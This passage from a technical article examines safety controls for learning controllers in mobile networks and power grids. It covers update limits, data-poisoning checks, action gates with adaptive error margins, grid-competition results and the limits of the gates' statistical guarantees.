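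The theory behind Atlas's exploration, which Liu and colleagues call safe, limits the total loss over many steps but not the loss in any single step. The first setting tried on the live network was the one ranked highest in the simulator, and it scored 0.65 against a target of 0.9. An operator could avoid much of that shortfall by starting with more resources than the simulator recommends and reducing them gradually.

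### Controls on each update

The limits described so far apply to what the model does. Engineers can also control how it changes, wherever it learns.

PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, commonly 20 percent, in one update. Liu and colleagues chose it for OnSlicing partly because an alternative, DDPG, tends to perform erratically during training, which would have triggered the fallback too often. But small changes add up. If an action's probability rises by 20 percent in each of ten updates, it goes from 10 to 62 percent. Engineers should therefore also compare each new version with the last one they approved, for example by running both on the past month's measurements and rejecting the new one if it would act differently in more than 5 percent of hours.

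**Rate.** TwinLoop's results with four retrainings per change show that more frequent updates are not always better. Frequent updates also leave less time to notice harm. If it takes nine days to detect a rise in dropped calls, a program that updates daily will have had nine versions by then, and engineers won't know which one caused it. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful and that the tests miss one harmful update in 20. A harmful version would then pass the tests about once every four years with weekly updates, and about 44 times a year with hourly updates.

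Capping how often the model may act is also useful. BALLAST's agent can't change the network's addresses more than once every two minutes, whatever it learns.

**Data.** Before training on new measurements, the software should check them against something that an attacker would struggle to fake and a faulty counter would be unlikely to reproduce. BALLAST uses the fact that the amount of water in a tank can change only by what flows in and out. If the twin and the sensors agree with each other but not with the flows, someone may have falsified the sensor data and the twin may have learned from it. If the twin and the sensors suddenly disagree while the sensor readings still match the flows, the twin is probably wrong. When attackers could poison 10 percent of the twin's training data, these checks cut their success rate from 78.5 to 12.1 percent. An attacker who falsifies both the sensor readings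 and the command logs can still evade the checks.

A mobile operator could compare the traffic that each base station reports with the traffic that the core network counts for the same site. If the two figures differ, the model should stop learning until someone has found out why.

An update should not take effect until it has passed the same sandbox tests as any other retrained model. In the DCVerse design, a digital twin tries out every candidate action, and an expert can review the result before anything reaches the cooling system. A model that learns on the live network can meet the testing requirement by training a copy of itself. The approved version stays in control while the copy learns from the results, and the copy takes over only after passing the tests. The agent then explores only as much as the approved version does. New versions also need a small canary release, and the previous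 version needs to be saved in case of a rollback.

**Coordination.** When several agents share resources, OnSlicing uses prices to keep their combined requests within capacity. If the slices together request more of a resource than exists, its manager raises the price:

β_new = max(0, β + ε(total requested − capacity))

where β is the price and ε the step size. Each agent then revises its request, weighing the price against the damage to its own slice and the distance from what it originally wanted. This avoids the unfairness of cutting every request by the same amount, because a slice that can spare capacity gives up more. Agents and managers needed an average of only 1.83 exchanges per decision, since each round starts from the previous prices. When the researchers added large random errors to the revised requests, the violation rate rose from zero to 2.57 percent, still below the 3.66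 percent that resulted from scaling every request down.

Prices coordinate the agents' actions but not the timing of their learning. If two xApps on the same cells update in the same week and service gets worse, engineers can't tell which one caused it. The operator can update one at a time and keep the others frozen, or retrain them together in a twin, as TwinLoop does with its cars, so that they adapt to each other before any new version reaches the live network.

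## Checking each action against a model of the network

An action gate checks each action a controller proposes, whereas canary releases and update tests evaluate the controller over days or weeks. The gate predicts the action's result, adds a margin for error, and allows the action only if every result within that margin is safe.

Suppose the cell-sleep program proposes putting a capacity cell to sleep, and a model predicts that this will raise the coverage cell's utilization to 45 percent. If such predictions are usually right to within 10 percent, the true figure should lie between 40.5 and 49.5 percent. The gate allows the action if the limit is 50 percent but blocks it if the limit is 48 percent, even though the prediction is below both. Unlike a shield based on fixed rules, the gate calculates the consequences of each action, so it depends on accurate predictions.

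### Simulating actions on a power grid

Power grids have the longest record of such checks. Their operators often simulate an action before they take it, and agents can do the same in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE and its partners started in 2019. The competitions use Grid2Op, open-source software that simulates a grid in five-minute steps, typically over a simulated week. Demand and renewable output vary, and lines fail. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects, which can overload other lines and end in a blackout. An agent can redirect power cheaply by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations, or it can change the output of power plants, which is expensive.

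The larger grid in the 2020 competition had more than 70,000 possible switching actions. Before choosing one, an agent could call a function that calculated the action's effect on the grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that all of the top ten teams on both tracks used this function. Most of these teams had trained their agents with RL, but none relied on the trained policy alone to choose actions. One runner-up used no learning and simulated actions from a list of 200.

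The winning team, from Baidu, describes its method in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). A neural network proposes 100 actions, and the simulator removes those that break the grid's rules. The agent then takes the remaining action that leaves the lowest load on the most heavily loaded line. On the track with surprise line failures, the agent scored 59 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and surviving every week scores 80. The runner-up scored 47. When the network proposed only one action, so that the simulator had no alternatives to compare, the agent did about as well as earlier RL methods.

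These agents relied on a single predicted number, with no margin for error. Zhou and colleagues warn that the simulated result can differ from the real one, and the function can't predict the next line failure. If several agents share a grid, each agent's simulation also leaves out the others' next actions. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for that case, developed with grid operators.

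#### Looking further ahead

An action that looks good after five minutes can cause trouble after thirty. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested an agent that searches through sequences of simulated actions on a small grid with 14 substations. The best agent without such a search kept the grid running for 91.8 percent of a four-week period on average. The searching agent averaged 92.8 percent with its original reward and 98.4 percent with a simpler reward that counted only survival, so most of the gain didn't come from the search alone.

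The clearest evidence for checking each action comes from *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026). Its controller gathers candidate actions from several sources, simulates each for ten minutes of grid time, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the grid is already overloaded, it also checks up to 40 minutes ahead. The researchers removed one part of the controller at a time and ran each version on the same 764 simulated weeks.

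| Controller | Weeks completed, of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without the 40-minute check | 688 |
| Without the optimizer | 631 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| The optimizer alone, unchecked | 70 |

The optimizer is an existing program that adjusts power plants, renewable output and storage using a simplified model of the grid. On its own it did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it left the power plants unable to balance supply and demand. The controller checks the optimizer's proposals in a simulation, and removing the optimizer hurt the controller more than removing any other part. A program that often proposes harmful actions can therefore be valuable if something reliable filters its proposals.

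In the final test of a 2026 competition, the controller completed 189 of 208 weeks. It had no learned decision rule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried learned parts in earlier versions, but these brought no detectable benefit. The controller made 99 percent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds each.

The controller's simulations leave out unannounced line failures, and it avoids most of these failures by exploiting a rule of the competition. The simulated attacker cannot strike a region where one of its target lines is already disconnected, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region. This cut attacks over the 764 weeks from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not prevent failures caused by storms, and it would leave the grid weaker. The controller also disconnects these lines without first simulating the result. It still completed 679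 weeks when it didn't use this tactic.

The table also shows that a gate needs a safe alternative to the actions it blocks. On a strained grid, doing nothing usually ends in a blackout, so blocking every action is not safe. The cell-sleep program is an easier case because the only downside of leaving the cell on is higher energy use.

### Checks before a grid operator acts

On real grids, people still make the final decision. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool from Elia Group, which runs transmission grids in Belgium and Germany. Planners at two European grid operators are evaluating the tool for choosing the next day's switching actions.

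The tool scans tens of thousands of switching plans per second with a simplified model of the grid, then checks a selection of the promising ones with a more accurate but far slower model. For each of these, it calculates how overloaded the grid would become if any one line or other component failed. This provides a margin for equipment failures, but not for errors in the model. One of the two test grids has 752 such failures to check. The tool tries the 20 worst first and drops a plan if it makes the overloads worse. A plan doesn't have to remove every overload, because planners deal with the rest afterwards, for example by changing the output of power plants.

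The whole process takes less than 15 minutes. Planners have about 45 minutes for this task in Germany and 30 in Belgium, and they need the remaining time to review the proposals. The tool doesn't check short circuits or whether the grid stays stable in the seconds after a switch, so Westerbeck and colleagues rely on the operators for those studies.

TenneT, which operates the Dutch transmission grid, has a similar tool called GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision aid in a transmission operator's control room. The tool shows the evidence for and against several options instead of giving one recommendation to accept or reject. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that simple switching plans from GridOptions could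 cut line congestion by 10 to 20 percent, but that the tool covered only eight substations and was fast enough only for planning the next day.

RTE and TenneT are also partners in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for critical networks. The project's test plan has 62 key performance indicators and 12 scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. LF Energy's *AI4REALNET LFE TAC* (2026) gives April 2026 as the planned date for combining the project's software on a virtual machine at RTE.

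### Fitting a model to a mobile network

Grid operators know where their lines run and can calculate power flows from physical laws. A mobile network's response to a command also depends on where users are, how buildings affect the signal and how each vendor's software allocates capacity. A gate for xApps therefore needs a model fitted to measurements and a way to estimate the model's error. *OpenTwin* describes a system that tries to provide both.

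#### Inferring the settings

The system first works out which simulator settings would reproduce the network's measurements. The researchers ran the simulator 300 times with different known settings and trained a model on the results to infer the settings from the measurements. On runs the model hadn't seen, the average error was 4 percent for packet size and 11 percent for bandwidth, but 147 percent for the size of the data buffers. The buffers never came close to full in these runs, so their size had no effect on the measurements.

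The system then tries variations of the inferred settings in about 20 simulator runs and keeps the version whose output is closest to the real measurements. In one test this cut the mismatch from 18.9 to 10.3 percent, but only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved closer to their true values, and the others moved further away.

#### Correcting the output

The next stage leaves the settings alone and corrects the simulator's output, much as a forecaster might correct a thermometer that always reads high. In one version of the correction,

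measured value ≈ a × simulated value + b

where the system updates a and b after every measurement. It runs two such filters. One follows gradual changes and the other adapts faster to sudden ones, and the system gives more weight to whichever has recently been more accurate. This calibration is what cut the twin's median error from 14.4–34.9 percent to 2.7–6.5 percent on simulated networks.

For a harder test, the researchers replaced the "physical" network with OpenAirInterface, open-source 5G software that runs on real base stations, and connected it to the phones by a software link instead of radio. The two systems had only four KPIs in common. The average error for these was 0.2 to 4.9 percent in steady conditions and 10 to 20 percent when traffic changed. The errors were higher with changing traffic partly because one cell fell idle, which turned small absolute errors into large percentages.

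#### Noticing drift

Calibration can't rescue a simulator whose settings no longer resemble the network at all. A drift detector therefore keeps a running score, E, which starts at 1. After each measurement, the detector multiplies E by

exp(δz − δ²/2)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the twin's error exceeds its normal level, and δ is the size of shift to look for. With δ at 1, a normal error (z = 0) multiplies E by 0.61, and an error three standard deviations too high multiplies it by 12. If the alarm sounds when E reaches 1,000, three such errors in a row are enough. The real detector averages over several values of δ, because nobody knows the size of the shift beforehand. After an alarm, the system infers the settings again and restarts the simulator.

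Like the sequential test for canary releases, this detector can check the data constantly without accumulating false alarms. The researchers set several detectors to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and fed them 5,000 measurements with no drift. Their detector gave a false alarm in 2.3 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent for an ordinary test repeated after every measurement. In eight runs with OpenAirInterface, it detected five of the eight scripted traffic changes one measurement after they began. It also detected a real failure of the traffic source. The other three changes triggered no alarm. One happened while the system was already updating its settings, and the calibration alone was enough to handle the other two.

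### The gate and its margin

An xApp has at most a second to decide, but the full simulator takes about two minutes to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six users. The gate therefore uses a much simpler formula. If a sleeping cell had traffic, the formula moves all of it to the least busy neighbour, adds some load because the displaced phones will have weaker signals, and lowers their signal quality by a fixed amount. A decision takes a few millionths of a second. The formula can be too optimistic because phones usually connect to the strongest signal rather than the least busy cell, so the margin has to make up for this.

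The gate sets the margin from its own past errors. After each decision, it compares the prediction with the measured result and updates the margin q:

q_new = max(0, q + γ(e − α))

Here e is 1 if the error, as a percentage of the prediction, was larger than the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The operator sets the error budget α, which is the share of misses it will accept. The step size is γ.

The following example uses a budget of 0.1, a step size of 1 and a limit of 50 percent on the coverage cell's utilization. The numbers are invented.

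| Decision | Margin | Predicted utilization if the capacity cell sleeps | Range | Gate | Error afterwards | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 45% | 40.5–49.5% | Allows | 12% (measured 50.4%) | 10.9% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 45.5% | 40.5–50.5% | Refuses | 5% (predicted 30% with the cell on, measured 31.5%) | 10.8% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 45% | 40.1–49.9% | Allows | 4.4% (measured 47%) | 10.7% |

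The first decision is a false approval, because the gate allowed the action and utilization then exceeded the limit. Each miss raises the margin by 0.9 points and each accurate prediction lowers it by 0.1, so the margin stops drifting only when one decision in ten is a miss.

With several KPIs, the error is a weighted average. If two KPIs have equal weight and the margin is 10 percent, either could be off by 20 percent while the other is exactly right. The gate has to allow for both possibilities, which is probably one reason it is conservative.

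### What the gate allowed and refused

In the experiments, a result counted as safe if each cell's load stayed at or below 50 percent and users' signal quality stayed above −12 decibels. The second limit is very loose, because at −12 decibels interference and noise together are about 16 times as strong as the signal.

**Coverage**, the share of decisions in which the result fell within the predicted range, should have been 90 percent but was 84 percent when conditions drifted and 85 percent with bursty traffic. The runs lasted only 27 to 35 decisions, during which the margin grew by at most 1.75 points. It needed to grow by 3.5 to 9.6 points. Coverage was also 85 percent with OpenAirInterface.

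False approvals were nevertheless rare, making up 0.16 percent of decisions in the worst drift scenario with a budget of 5 percent. At every budget, at least 70 percent of the misses came when the gate had already blocked the action, so they did no harm. Without a gate, an xApp broke the limits in 35 percent of decisions in normal conditions and 11 percent under drift.

The gate also blocks some safe actions, which reduces the energy saved. The researchers compared it with an imaginary gate that knows every outcome in advance. At the loosest budget, 30 percent, the real gate allowed 47 percent of the safe actions and captured 40 percent of the achievable energy saving. An operator would probably choose a stricter budget and save less.

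The gate was at least selective, allowing 26.5 percent of the actions proposed by a safe policy but only 1.9 percent of those proposed by a policy designed to be unsafe. It also allowed a fifth of the actions proposed by a cell-sleep policy that the researchers had trained entirely in the twin.

#### A test with real radios

The researchers also tested the gate on POWDER, using one real base station and one commercial 5G modem, cabled together through a device that weakens the signal by a chosen amount. The gate checked actions that weakened the signal, and throughput had to stay above 30 Mbit/s. With an 11 percent margin, it approved every step up to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. When the researchers carried out the refused steps anyway, throughput fell below the limit at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35. The gate therefore made one unnecessary refusal and no false approvals.

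This shows that the gate can work on a real radio link. But the margin was fixed in this session, so the test did not measure how well the update rule works. Weakening one signal is also much simpler than moving a sleeping cell's users to its neighbours.

#### Commands that had no effect

A gate also needs to check whether the network carried out the action. In the version of OpenAirInterface that the researchers tested, the base-station software reported success for every control command without passing any to the scheduler, which allocates radio capacity. When they connected a second maker's software, it applied a command, but the controller recorded that it had not, because the two sides used different versions of the protocol and read the same byte differently.

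Either fault could mislead the cell-sleep program. Suppose the base station reports that a cell is asleep when it is still on. The gate would then adjust its margin by comparing its prediction for a sleeping cell with measurements from an unchanged network. *OpenTwin* therefore confirms each command at the scheduler. An operator without access to the scheduler could instead check the measurements for traffic, since a sleeping cell should carry none.

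Of the seven compatibility faults found, five can't appear when one company supplies both the controller and the base station. Some crashed the controller. An operator that buys from several vendors should therefore test the exact combination it will use.

### What the guarantee covers

The gate comes with a mathematical guarantee. Over T decisions,

share of false approvals ≤ α + (B + γ) ÷ (γT)

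where B is the largest error that the gate distinguishes. The reasoning is simple. Every false approval is a miss, and every miss raises the margin. Once the margin reaches B there can be no more misses, so in the long run accurate predictions have to balance them. Nothing in this depends on how the network behaves or on how good the prediction formula is. A bad formula leads to a wide margin and many refusals, which costs energy but not safety.

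The second term shrinks only as decisions accumulate, and the experiments were short. The reported growth of the margin implies a step size of about 0.05. If B is 10 points, which is probably too low given how far the margin needed to grow, the second term for 30 decisions is 10.05 ÷ 1.5, or 6.7. With a budget of 10 percent, the guarantee then limits false approvals to 680 percent of decisions, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 100 percent anyway. The table gives the limit for other cases with the same budget.

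| Step size | 30 decisions | 300 decisions | 3,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 680% | 77% | 17% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 17% | 11% | 10% |

A large step size makes the guarantee useful sooner but makes the gate nearly useless. With a step size of 10, a single miss raises the margin by 9 points, and the gate would refuse almost every action until several accurate predictions had lowered the margin. With a step size of 0.05, a program that makes one decision an hour needs about four months to reach 3,000 decisions. The low rate of false approvals in the experiments was measured over short runs, so the guarantee does not support it.

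Even after years of operation, the guarantee would limit false approvals only as a share of all decisions, including refusals, rather than as a share of allowed actions. If the gate made 1,000 decisions, refused 900 and allowed 100, and all 100 turned out badly, the share would be 10 percent, exactly the limit. In the comparison with perfect foresight, 7.7 percent of the allowed actions were unsafe.

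Refusals also affect the margin. After a refusal the cell stays on, so the gate scores its prediction for a cell left on, which is usually easier to get right than its prediction for a cell put to sleep. This is why the second decision in the worked example lowered the margin. If a gate refuses most actions, its margin could end up suited to cells left on but too small for cells put to sleep. Engineers could instead update the margin only after approved actions. The same arithmetic would then limit the share of approved actions that go wrong, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. But after a run of misses the gate may refuse everything, and with no approved actions to update it, the margin would never shrink. Engineers would then have to restart the gate with supervised trials.

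The budget also doesn't account for when false approvals happen or how severe they are. A budget of 5 percent allows an hourly program 1.2 false approvals per day in each sector, and they could all fall in the evening rush. A coverage cell at 51 percent utilization counts the same as a full one. An operator could account for severity by running two gates, one with a limit of 50 percent utilization and a budget of 10 percent, and another with a limit of 90 percent and a budget of 1 percent. The second gate needs more data before it can start because, according to *OpenTwin*, n calibration periods can't support a budget smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1). A budget of 1 percent therefore takes at least 99 periods, and the longest runs in the experiments had 39.
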